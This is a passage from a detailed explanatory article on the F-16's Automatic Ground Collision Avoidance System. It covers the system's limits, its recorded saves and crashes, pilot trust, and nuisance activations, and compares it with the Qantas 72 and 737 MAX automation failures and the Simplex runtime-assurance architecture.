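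Standing down was probably the right response to the bad data, because a recovery starts by rolling the wings level, and a roll based on a false horizon could have made things worse. But the same failure disoriented the pilot and took away the system meant to protect disoriented pilots. Estimates of the system's benefit will be too optimistic for accidents of this kind if they treat those two events as independent.

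### What the pilot can control

The pilot can stop a recovery at any time, according to Fabara's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*. In the 1998 version, cancelling a recovery with the stick took a forward push of 19 pounds. The pilot could also tighten the pull-up by adding to the autopilot's pull, but only up to the point where the wings would stall.

Pilots can also adjust when the system acts. The 1998 version had an active mode, a low-level mode, and standby for phases when it would not intervene. On the F-16 that crashed in South Korea, the pilot could set the terrain clearance before the flight. A larger clearance leaves more room for error but makes the recovery begin sooner, which is a nuisance for pilots who need to fly low.

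The pilot is usually warned before a takeover. Two chevrons appear on the head-up display, the glass panel in front of the pilot, and converge to form an X. In 1998 they appeared five seconds before the recovery, and FlightGlobal reports the same interval for the later system. Suplisson attributes the production F-16's warning to separate software, the Predictive Ground Collision Avoidance System, which assumes that the pilot will pull only 4 g. In the worked example, the aircraft loses about 594 metres of height in a 4-g pull, instead of 450. If both systems use the same clearance, that difference alone puts the warning about 0.8 seconds before the takeover.

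A pilot who notices a problem can start a recovery without waiting for the computer by using the Pilot Activated Recovery System (PARS), which returns the aircraft to wings-level flight with the nose slightly high. PARS began as a test aid because engineers worried that a helmet-mounted display might disorient pilots flying low at night. In tests in the early 1990s, pilots used it several times to recover from unintended attitudes. They activated it with the gun trigger in the test aircraft, while production aircraft have a switch on the panel to the pilot's left.

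When the nose is low, PARS flies the same roll and 5-g pull as Auto GCAS, but it does not account for terrain, and the pilot has to activate it early enough. PARS also depends on some of the same equipment as Auto GCAS. On the aircraft in South Korea, the failure of Auto GCAS made PARS unavailable too, although the pilot did not try to use it.

### Where protection runs out

The system relies on a map for the height of the ground, so its accuracy depends on the map's. The first release of the shuttle data contained gaps, false peaks and false pits, and Suplisson considers it unacceptable for this use. The F-16 uses a later version in which the US mapping agency filled the gaps. The shuttle survey covered only latitudes between 60 degrees north and 56 degrees south, which leaves out most of Alaska, so flights there need heights from another source.

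The terrain map partly includes buildings and trees, because the shuttle's radar recorded the first surface that reflected its signal, which could be a roof or the top of a forest. That makes the data safer for collision avoidance than a map of bare earth. But the survey does not include masts built after February 2000, and its grid, with points 90 metres apart, may have missed thin towers and power lines. The F-16's predictive warning system also uses a separate database of man-made obstructions. In the design that Griffin and colleagues describe, Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with the terrain data alone, so it may not protect against obstacles missing from that data.

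Low speed also limits recovery. The production system can adapt to a weaker pull, but it will not attempt a recovery if the aircraft lacks the lift to pull at least 2 g. Engine power matters too, because the aircraft may have to climb over whatever is ahead. In 1998 the system called out "Power! Power!" if the aircraft was too slow to climb properly, but it relied on the pilot to move the throttle, which an unconscious pilot could not do.

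Damage is harder to allow for because the prediction is based on mass, configuration and thrust, which do not describe a bent wing or a jammed control surface. A damaged aircraft might pull up more slowly than predicted, and the recovery would then begin too late.

The designers made the protection switch off in some phases of flight. Griffin and colleagues confirm that the later system, like the 1998 version, goes into standby when the landing gear is down. A landing aircraft has to descend towards the ground, so the usual test would keep interrupting it. The 1998 version also went into standby when the pilot opened the air refuelling door or selected the alternate flaps.

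Several F-16 operators asked for protection during landing. Griffin and colleagues report that most past accidents with the gear down involved a failure to hold the correct glide path. A system for this phase would have to detect that the aircraft was misaligned with the runway and fly it around for another attempt. The engineers studied such a recovery and found it would be difficult to integrate and likely to cause nuisance activations. They instead proposed an automatic landing system, with help ranging from cues on the head-up display to a fully automatic touchdown.

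## The service record from 2014 to 2026

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its newer F-16s in September 2014, and the system saved its first pilot that November. The pilot was making a steep strafing attack and left the pull-up too late. When the system took over, he pulled back on the stick as well and reached 7 G. Air Force Magazine reports that he recovered 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic recovery would have managed alone. (Amy Burns of AFRL also told the magazine that the recovery came just over 500 feet up, which is closer to the unaided figure.)

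The second save came less than two months later, on a training flight over the Mediterranean. The pilot wrote to thank AFRL's engineers and mentioned that he had known both F-16 pilots who died in ground collisions that winter.

### How many aircraft and pilots

The most recent total, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved, comes from the manufacturer's web page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Tal Galaor, who runs the company's Israeli subsidiary, repeated it as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

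Most of the other published totals are lower because they are older. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved after a July 2020 incident. Its later page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, raises this to 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Each total has one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the F-16s had two pilots aboard.

The Air Force Safety Center also counts F-22 saves. The F-22 is a stealth fighter with a simpler version of the system. *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) gives the center's November 2022 count as 11 F-16s, three F-22s and 15 people saved. That total of 15 people matches AFRL's 12 F-16 pilots plus one pilot for each F-22. Seven months earlier, The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) had put the F-16 figure at 12. This looks like a slip, because the story it was summarising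 credited the system with saving 12 people in total, 11 F-16 pilots and one F-22 pilot.

Lockheed accepts only one of the F-22 cases. By its count, the total saved by December 2026 was 13 aircraft and 14 pilots. If the other F-22 cases are included, the total was 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

Ten of the 12 F-16 saves came in the first six years and two in the next six. If saves were equally likely in both periods, two or fewer would fall in the second only about one time in 50. Either pilots have needed saving less often, or the published totals omit some later saves.

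### Arizona, May 2016

The best-documented save took place over Arizona on 5 May 2016, when a student pilot passed out. The student, who came from an allied air force and had the call sign Ocho, was practising dogfighting with Major Luke O'Sullivan, an instructor in the Arizona Air National Guard. Ocho rolled and pulled into a hard turn at about 17,000 feet and more than 400 knots, watching the instructor's aircraft. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) gives the peak load as 8.4 G, and other accounts range from 8 to nearly 9. Ocho told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that he had none of the tunnel vision that usually warned him.

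AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes how the aircraft rolled upside down and dived at 55 degrees in full afterburner. IFLScience's *Watch as a jet's autopilot kicks in*, citing Aviation Week, gives a top speed of 750 miles per hour. At that speed and angle, an aircraft loses about 900 feet of altitude per second.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, O'Sullivan radioed "two recover" three times ("two" being the student's position in the formation), at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The cockpit's automatic voice warned of low altitude just before 11,000 feet but did not order the pilot to pull up until around 8,000. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third radio call, so the recovery had probably begun before the order to pull up.

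Ocho woke to his instructor shouting. He was confused for about a second, then saw the ground coming up and pulled back on the stick. The aircraft was already rolling upright by then, and his pull added to the automatic one. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro gives the lowest altitude as just under 4,400 feet, presumably measured from sea level.

O'Sullivan could not tell from his own cockpit whether the student or the computer had recovered the aircraft. The two pilots worked it out after landing, from the head-up display recording.

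Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* uses information from the Safety Center to describe two similar cases that followed in 2020 over the Nevada Test and Training Range. On 23 January an F-16 pilot passed out at 15,800 feet, and the system took over about 2,600 feet above the ground. On 16 July another passed out at 17,000 feet, and the system took over at about 4,000 feet. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped. The Safety Center concluded that neither would have acted in time without the system.

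### The F-22's fixed floor

The Air Force also uses the name Auto GCAS for the F-22's system, which keeps AFRL's recovery manoeuvre but, unlike the F-16's, does not scan terrain. Instead, the pilot sets a minimum altitude before or during the flight, and the software treats it as the ground. Engineers call this a "line in the sky". The 412th Test Wing's *Sky Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* dates the system's first test mission to July 2013.

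A fixed floor suits flights over the sea or at high altitude. It is less useful in mountains, where a floor above the peaks would interfere with flying in the valleys and a lower one would not protect the pilot from the peaks.

Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* sets out the three F-22 cases:

- **Gulf of Mexico, December 2016.** A disoriented pilot did not notice that the nose was low and was descending at 9,400 feet per minute. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet and the pilot recovered by hand, losing only another 110 feet.
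- **Alaska, June 2020.** A pilot flying in cloud was looking at a cockpit display and let the aircraft bank to 135 degrees, which is past vertical and partly upside down. The software took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 miles per hour. The recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground.
- **Pacific, March 2021.** A pilot lost sight of an opponent in a practice dogfight and dived towards the sea while searching for it. The software took over at 4,520 feet, with the nose 42 degrees down and the aircraft travelling at some 800 miles per hour. It stopped the descent at 1,730 feet.

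The Safety Center and the F-22 programme office count all three as saves. A separate Pentagon safety office reviewed the incident reports and pilot interviews and accepted only the Alaska case. Lockheed follows that judgement because the F-22's software had not recorded enough data for the company to run the analysis it normally does for F-16 activations.

The 2016 case is the weakest evidence for automatic takeover because the system did not take control. At that rate of descent, the pilot was more than three seconds from the 1,000-foot floor and nearly ten from the water when the alert sounded. The Safety Center called it a save because the pilot would probably have gone through the floor or hit the sea without the alert, but those are very different outcomes. The case does show that a warning can save a pilot who is awake and has a few seconds to respond.

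In the Pacific case the computer did take over, and the aircraft pulled out of its dive with 1,730 feet to spare. It had been losing nearly 800 feet a second, so the recovery could have started about two seconds later and still succeeded. If the pilot had looked up and pulled back on the stick in that time, he or she would have survived without the system. This may be why reviewers disagreed, although the Pentagon office's detailed reasoning is not public.

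### What a save proves

Counting an event as a save means judging that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. In explaining its decisions, the Safety Center relies on whether the pilot knew about the danger and whether the pilot would have reacted in time.

The F-16 system's late activation makes this easier to judge. Unless its data are wrong, the system takes over when the pilot has less than a second left to begin a proper recovery. A pilot who has not pulled up by then has probably not noticed the danger.

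The clearest cases involve unconscious pilots. According to the U.S. Air Force investigation of a fatal G-LOC crash in 2018, a pilot is completely incapacitated for 2 to 38 seconds and then, after waking, impaired for another 2 to 97. In Arizona, the aircraft would have lost about 900 feet during Ocho's one second of confusion.

Even so, a pilot who passes out will not necessarily crash. The Safety Center recorded eight G-LOC incidents across several aircraft types in fiscal year 2020, including the two in Nevada. The other six ended without injury, damage or an automatic takeover. The Nevada cases count as saves because of where the aircraft were heading when the pilots passed out.

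The pilots who woke began helping only after the automatic recovery had started, so their help does not weaken those cases much. But their extra pull added to the clearance, so the aircraft's lowest height is a poor measure of how close it came to crashing.

The case of the strafing pilot in 2014 is harder to judge. He was awake and able to pull 7 G, while the system's timing assumed 5. Even at the rate of descent in Arizona, he would have taken almost two seconds to descend through his 1,680 feet of clearance, and strafing dives are usually slower. He could probably have started the same pull a second or so later and still missed the ground. No one can know whether he would have, but he was already later than pilots normally choose to be.

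Lockheed has a commercial interest in a high count, and the Air Force has an interest in showing that its investment worked. Lockheed nevertheless used the stricter count for the F-22. The G-LOC cases are solid evidence that the system has kept F-16 pilots alive, even if a few of the other saves are debatable.

### Crashes since 2014

A count of saves excludes crashes the system failed to prevent. On 4 April 2018, an F-16 of the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, crashed during a practice in Nevada, killing the pilot. Air Force investigators found that he had passed out, one of the main dangers Auto GCAS was built to protect against.

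The pilot had flown upside down for about 22 seconds, which pushed blood towards his head and slowed his heart. He then pulled into a descending half-loop and reached 8.56 G within five seconds, before his circulation could adjust. Investigators call this the push-pull effect. He made no deliberate control inputs for the next five seconds and began to pull only at 406 feet above the ground. The safety observer radioed him to recover just as the aircraft hit.

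At that dive angle, a safe recovery was impossible below 2,300 feet. Based on the investigators' altitudes, the aircraft appears to have dropped below this height about two seconds after the pilot lost consciousness. A working Auto GCAS should therefore have had time to act.

The Aviation Safety Network identifies the aircraft as a Block 52, one of the newer F-16 production versions that the Air Force had been fitting with Auto GCAS since 2014. Yet the investigators do not mention the system in their account of the flight or their review of the aircraft's systems, which is a serious omission for a crash of this kind. Their list of abbreviations, compiled from the findings and witness testimony, has no entry for it either. The system may have been absent, switched off, on standby or faulty. The pilot had crossed the other aircraft at about 300 feet less than a minute earlier, and such display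 flying is an obvious reason to disable the system, but the investigators do not say that anyone did.

On the night of 8 December 2020, an F-16C of the Wisconsin Air National Guard crashed in a forest in Michigan, killing the pilot. The U.S. Air Force also investigated this accident. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 245458* lists the aircraft as a Block 30, an older model with analogue flight controls. The Air Force did not expect to start fitting Auto GCAS to those aircraft until early 2022. The accident therefore belongs to the period when part of the fleet flew without the system, and it is not evidence of how well the system works.

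The clearest case of an F-16 being lost despite having Auto GCAS is the 2023 crash in South Korea, where the electrical failure that disoriented the pilot also disabled the system.

### Results against the forecasts

According to AFRL's page on the system, it can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions, the same figure Skoog drew from the 1998 tests. In service, the system is sometimes off or unable to act. If the Thunderbirds aircraft carried it, equipped F-16s have had 12 saves and at least two crashes that automatic recovery might have prevented, a success rate of at most 86 per cent. That percentage is very rough because there are so few cases, and any unpublished saves would raise it. Still, it suggests that 98 per cent describes the performance of the recovery software rather than the protection pilots get in service.

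Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at AFRL, said that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the newer American F-16s. He said this after the Thunderbirds crash and before the one in South Korea.

Ground collisions per flight hour, the measure Burns used for the earlier warning systems, would test such claims better, but AFRL, Lockheed and the Safety Center publish saves for Auto GCAS rather than a rate. The whole F-16 fleet had about 2.6 ground collisions a year between 1992 and 2004, and the part equipped with Auto GCAS has since had about one save a year. These figures are close enough to make it plausible that most of the saved aircraft would have crashed. They cannot show how far the accident rate fell, because the size of the fleet and the amount of flying also changed.

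The system has saved far fewer aircraft and lives than forecast before it entered service. In 2009 the Pentagon expected ground collision avoidance to save the Air Force 81 aircraft and 62 lives over 25 years. Spread evenly, that would be about 39 aircraft and 30 lives in the first 12 years, but the system saved at most 15 aircraft and 16 lives. Slow installation explains some of the gap, since about a third of the Air Force's F-16s still lacked the system in 2022.

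Shapiro reports a later, more modest forecast that the system would save at least 14 aircraft, 10 lives and $530 million over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. The system has already saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

The forecast of lives saved is not quite comparable with the actual count, though, because the forecast allowed for pilots who would have ejected, while the count includes everyone on board. The 1992–2004 accidents killed 24 people and destroyed 34 aircraft. At that ratio, 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine people. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because several of the saved pilots were unconscious and could not have ejected.

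### Other aircraft and other air forces

The F-35 was the next aircraft to receive the full system, starting in 2019 rather than around 2024, as the Air Force had planned in 2015. According to Asia Times, 92 per cent of American F-35As had the software by July 2020, and by 2022 nearly all of them did. The Safety Center's count of November 2022 included no F-35 saves. This is not surprising so early on, because the programme office expects the system to prevent only about 26 ground collisions over the service life of a fleet that should exceed 3,200 aircraft.

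Progress was slower on older F-16s because the Air Force first had to develop and test the hybrid computer that lets their analogue flight controls work with the software. Lockheed Martin expected to field it in 2020. By 2021, the Safety Center expected fielding on more than 300 aircraft to start in early 2022.

Taiwan has waited longer for the same reason. It re-equipped its older F-16s and renamed them F-16Vs, but they still have analogue flight controls. Taiwan added Auto GCAS to its upgrade programme in 2019 and planned to finish in 2026. In early January 2026, an F-16V crashed into the sea. Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan's air force then wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff, asking him to speed up the work. In July 2026, the United States released new flight control software for joint testing and began delivering conversion kits in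 batches. Taiwan's defence ministry now expects to finish converting the fleet at the end of 2028.

Israel has also ordered the system for its F-16s. NEWSru.co.il reports that Galaor announced a contract worth tens of millions of dollars in December 2026. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) names Israel's defence ministry as the buyer.

Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would also begin installing the system on two carrier aircraft, the Super Hornet fighter and the Growler, which jams enemy radar.

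None of these aircraft has protection against mid-air collisions, which account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has developed a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft, and it completed a successful series of flight tests in 2017. For the system to work in service, aircraft must constantly exchange their positions and planned escape manoeuvres over a fast, encrypted data link. The test aircraft's link was not suitable for operational use, and AFRL was still looking for a replacement when it described the project after the 2020 saves.

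## Unwanted takeovers and pilots' trust

Counts of saves and crashes leave out the takeovers that pilots did not need. An automatic recovery system can go wrong in three ways. In a missed recovery, the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the system acts too late or not at all. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but takes over from a pilot who does not need help. In an erroneous activation, a fault or bad data causes the takeover, which may put a safe aircraft in danger.

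Engineers can reduce missed recoveries by making the system act earlier, but that causes more nuisance activations. Changing the timing does little to prevent erroneous activations, because false data can indicate an imminent crash even when the aircraft is flying level at a safe height.

### The trade-off in a simple case

Suppose that pilots diving at a practice target pull up, on average, 1.5 seconds before it would be too late, as they did in the 1997 tests, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. Suppose also that errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted recovery give the system's estimate of available reaction time a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. Both spreads are invented for illustration, and both follow a normal distribution. If the system takes over when its estimate falls to T seconds, then:

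chance of a missed recovery = Φ(−T/0.3)

chance of a nuisance activation = Φ((T − 1.5)/0.5)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.5 is the combined value of the two spreads. The first formula applies when the pilot does nothing, and the second when the pilot is about to pull up safely.

| Takeover at (seconds left) | Missed recoveries per 1,000 dives with no pilot response | Nuisance activations per 1,000 ordinary dives |
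|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 202 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 81 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 159 |
| 1.5 | less than 0.001 | 500 |

Moving the takeover from 0.5 seconds to 1.0 second almost eliminates missed recoveries. But ordinary dives are far more common than emergencies, and in about one in six of them the computer would take control from a competent pilot. If annoyed pilots switched the system off on 5 per cent of flights, the extra protection would be lost.

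Better data reduces both kinds of mistake. If the system's error is halved to 0.15 seconds and the takeover stays at 0.5 seconds, missed recoveries fall from 48 to 0.4 per 1,000 and nuisance activations fall from 23 to about 10.

A system that takes over late also has to pull up hard. The test pilots Lyons and colleagues interviewed accepted a recovery only if it was timely and aggressive, meaning that it used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. In a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second, an aircraft loses about 450 metres of height in a 5-g pull and about 870 in a 3-g pull. The gentler recovery would therefore have to start 2.4 seconds sooner, before most pilots would have thought of pulling up. It would be easier on the pilot's body but would interrupt far more attacks.

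### What F-16 pilots thought of the system

Accounts differ on how pilots first received Auto GCAS. Mark Skoog remembered pilots as easier to convince than flight control specialists. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides by US military researchers published by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots. AFRL psychologist Joseph Lyons also said that pilots initially disliked a system that took full control, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*. Skoog may have had an easier time because he could explain the system to pilots in person.

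Lyons, Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, and their colleagues studied F-16 pilots during the system's first years in service. The field study ran from 2015 to 2018 and included about 500 pilots, according to Lyons's *Trust Research in AFRL* (2021). The team ran an attitude survey and a round of interviews each year. The first year's interviews were semi-structured, so pilots could raise points the researchers had not thought of (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*). The researchers then drew common themes from the answers.

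| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust in the system | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high | About 34% |

The last column counts all activations, including those that pilots needed, and Lyons gives no separate figure for nuisance activations. At most about a third of the pilots in the final sample had experienced one. This does not show how often nuisance activations would occur per hour of ordinary flying, which the flight tests also left open.

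Some units flew with the system off in the first year, and pilots switched it off for formation flights. Lyons does not say how many did so or whether they continued. Because the Thunderbirds fly in close formation, this practice makes it more plausible that the system was disabled on their aircraft that crashed in 2018, but does not prove it.

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors left them unsure what it would do. Ho and colleagues found that pilots could keep an appropriate level of trust if they attributed an error to hardware. To the researchers' surprise, pilots also reported that activations had not damaged the system's reputation. In the second year, a new kind of nuisance activation caused growing concern. By the third year, a fix was on the way, and pilots understood the problem well enough to predict it.

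The system's saves did the most to raise trust. Lyons calls the Arizona student's recovery the tipping point because pilots could watch the cockpit video, which became "kind of legendary" among them. Pilots also liked the chevrons on the head-up display, which let them see a takeover coming. Instructors had pilots practise recoveries with the PARS switch so they could learn what a takeover felt like without waiting for an emergency.

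The rise in trust is probably real, but the samples shrank each year and may have included different pilots. The team also passed its results to the engineers, who used them to improve the system, so pilots in the third year were judging a better version. After a successful recovery, the pilot is alive to describe it and there is a video, but after a missed one there may be no surviving pilot or video. A few well-known saves can convince pilots that the system works, but pilots cannot work out from them how often it will fail.

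Too much trust would also be dangerous. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed Auto GCAS would always save them, or might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground. Ho and colleagues' interviews also suggested that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. By the third year, pilots were using them in strafing training and operations.

That could make strafing safer, because a pilot absorbed in aiming gets a clear cue to pull up. But a pilot who waits for the cue is relying on the computer instead of their own judgement. If the map or the navigation data is wrong, the cue and the automatic recovery may both come too late.

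### A design that does not predict the recovery

Auto GCAS times its takeovers by predicting the whole recovery. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) replace the prediction with a rule that uses only the aircraft's current state and the height of the terrain.

A control barrier function is a quantity that is positive while a system is within its safety limit and zero at the limit. In this design, it is the aircraft's height above a 100-metre buffer on top of the terrain:

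b = h − (terrain height + buffer)

Since a diving aircraft can be above the buffer and already too low to recover, the design also restricts how quickly b may shrink:

ḧ + k₂ḣ + k₁b ≥ 0

ḣ is the rate of climb, which is negative in a dive, and ḧ is the vertical acceleration. The rule requires more upward acceleration when the aircraft is descending faster or has less height left. The computer continually searches for the pitch rate (how fast the nose moves up or down) that satisfies the rule and is closest to the pilot's command. If the pilot's command already satisfies the rule, the computer changes nothing. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same aim for RTA in general, to keep the actual command as close as possible to the desired one without breaking a safety limit.

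A barrier that stays close to the pilot's command can still cause nuisances, because it can begin making small corrections long before the limit. A fighter pilot would feel those as an early, timid takeover. Altunkaya and Özkol choose the two gains, k₁ and k₂, to make the correction late and hard. In a steady descent, the rule first requires action when the height above the buffer equals the descent rate multiplied by k₂/k₁, so a smaller ratio means a later takeover.

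They fix k₁ at k₂²/4, which should bring the aircraft to the buffer without bouncing or a sluggish approach. An optimiser then searches for gains that give a sustained, forceful pull and bring the lowest point of the recovery close to the buffer. This is done in advance for a grid of 252 combinations of bank angle, pitch angle and speed, and the aircraft looks up the gains in flight. Further barriers roll the wings level and keep the pull from stalling or overloading the aircraft.

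All the evidence comes from simulation. A simulated F-16 started 850 dives at random speeds, heights and attitudes, and avoided the ground in 849. In the failed case, it started at 1,121 metres and 330 metres per second, banked at 97 degrees with its nose 65 degrees down. If it was moving roughly where its nose pointed, even a 9-g pull would use about 770 metres of height, leaving only about a second to roll upright and build up the load. The failure therefore had more to do with the starting position than with the design.

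The claim that the system is nuisance-free is harder to support. Altunkaya and Özkol measured how closely the pitch command resembled an ideal late, hard pull. They did not test whether a pilot would have pulled up anyway, which is what makes a takeover a nuisance. In a separate run, a simulated pilot kept pushing the nose down, and the pitch command chattered as the system repeatedly took control. No human pilot has judged whether that would be tolerable.

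The 850 dives were over flat ground, and the few mountain runs used smooth artificial terrain. None of the tests involved faulty sensors. The design could save computing power and might reduce nuisance activations, but it adds no protection against erroneous activations, because any error in the height carries directly into b.

### Qantas Flight 72

Two civil cases show what can happen when protective software acts on false data. Both involved software that responds to a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, and the normal remedy is to lower the nose. Neither case involved Auto GCAS or any other system for avoiding the ground.

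On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data units began sending brief bursts of false values, probably because its processor was attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. Australia's official investigation, the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), describes how the flight control computers failed to reject some of these values.

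The computers compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike but not several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. About two minutes after the fault began, the computers responded to the false data by commanding the nose down.

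The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but for about two seconds it had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he could return it to its assigned height, and almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, the computers commanded a second, milder dive, and the stick again had no effect at first. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt.

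The aircraft had plenty of redundancy, since two of the three units worked normally throughout, but it lacked logic to exclude a unit that repeatedly but briefly disagreed with the others. The faulty unit marked its attitude data as invalid but kept sending air data marked as valid. The pilot also had no override that worked immediately. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and extensive testing had failed to find the gap in the logic, which Airbus later closed by redesigning the software.

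The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, one level below catastrophic, because it judged a worse outcome very unlikely. The fault had caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours, which was rare enough for a hazardous event. If the fault could have destroyed the aircraft, that rate would have been about 36 times the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic events, although an estimate from a single event is very rough.

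### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could do more lasting harm. It could respond to a high angle of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published its findings in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Mechanics had replaced the left sensor the day before the crash. *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (Keneally, 2019) reports that the replacement was off by 21 degrees and that nobody had noticed. The aircraft had been hard to control on its previous flight. According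 to BAAA, an accident archive, a single falsely high reading could make the system push the nose down repeatedly.

The pilots could trim the nose back up with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could then start again. Pulling back on the column did not stop it. If the crew recognised the problem, they could stop MCAS by using other switches to disconnect the electric trim. But according to The Phnom Penh Post, the investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS. The investigators called both the design and its certification by US regulators inadequate.

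On 10 March 2019, MCAS again acted on a false sensor reading, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

Boeing's changes indicate what had been missing. Boeing says MCAS now operates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false angle-of-attack reading, and never commands more than the pilot can counter with the control column. The company also updated its manuals and training.

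Auto GCAS already has integrity checks and lets the pilot cancel a recovery. But engineers could not limit it to a single activation, because one hill may follow another. It therefore depends more heavily on detecting bad data.

### When a last resort can do harm

If the data are right, a last-resort system is unlikely to do much harm, because it is meant to act only when a crash is otherwise certain. Even a clumsy recovery then improves the pilot's odds, and a nuisance activation is usually just a hard pull-up that the pilot did not want.

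But the computer acts when its *data* indicate a crash, and real emergencies are rare. Suppose a fleet flies 200,000 hours a year and has one dive a year that needs an automatic recovery. If false data caused a takeover once every 100,000 hours, two of every three takeovers would be erroneous, even though the system had worked properly for almost every hour of flight. These numbers are invented, but the problem affects any system that constantly monitors for a very rare event.

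The harm from an erroneous takeover depends on which data are wrong. If the computer has the wrong height, it may pull up hard from level flight. At altitude that would probably only startle the pilot, but in close formation it could cause a collision with another aircraft. A false attitude is worse because the computer might roll an upright aircraft onto its back and then pull it towards the ground.

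Acting late gives no protection in that case, and a fast recovery leaves the pilot little time to stop it. The pilot in the 1995 save reacted half a second after the system did, long enough for the F-16's autopilot to roll the aircraft through 90 degrees. A fighter pilot at 200 feet has neither the minutes that the Lion Air crew had to deal with MCAS nor the altitude of the Qantas captain, who was at 37,000 feet.

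The last-resort argument therefore depends on independent checks on the data. Stricter checks also cause more missed recoveries, so engineers have to decide how many missed recoveries to accept, and regulators have to decide how often an avoidance system may itself cause a collision.

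## From the Simplex architecture to runtime assurance, 1998 to 2022

The software history of runtime assurance began with the problem of replacing industrial control software. Many factories and defence systems kept running outdated programs because stopping a large plant to replace its software is expensive and a fault in the new software can be disastrous. In the 1990s Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh, Danbing Seto and others at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers install new control software while the equipment is running, with a trusted program ready to take over if the new one goes wrong.

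### A simple program that guards a better one

Simplex pairs an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple one that performs worse, but that engineers have proved keeps the equipment within its limits. Decision software, which also needs proof, leaves the advanced controller in charge until the equipment nears those limits, then switches to the simple one. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

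In a 2001 paper, Sha called this principle "using simplicity to control complexity". In a 2008 thesis that Sha supervised, Crenshaw describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the result has the safety of the first and the features of the second.

Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast new program sorts a list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the result fails either test, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again, so the final list is always correct even if the new program is faulty.

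Another way to guard against software faults is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose among their outputs by vote. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, summarises Sha's objection that dividing the development budget among several versions can make a system less reliable, and that a simple, dependable core matters more than variety.

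An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program of complexity C, developed with effort E, completes a mission without failing with probability e^(−C/E). With C = 1 and E = 10, that is about 90 per cent. If the same effort is split equally among three versions, each succeeds 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of them is right only 83 per cent of the time, even if their failures are independent. A core with a tenth of the original complexity and half the original effort succeeds 98 per cent of the time. If the checking and switching work, the critical functions need only that core to work.

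### Simplex reaches the Air Force

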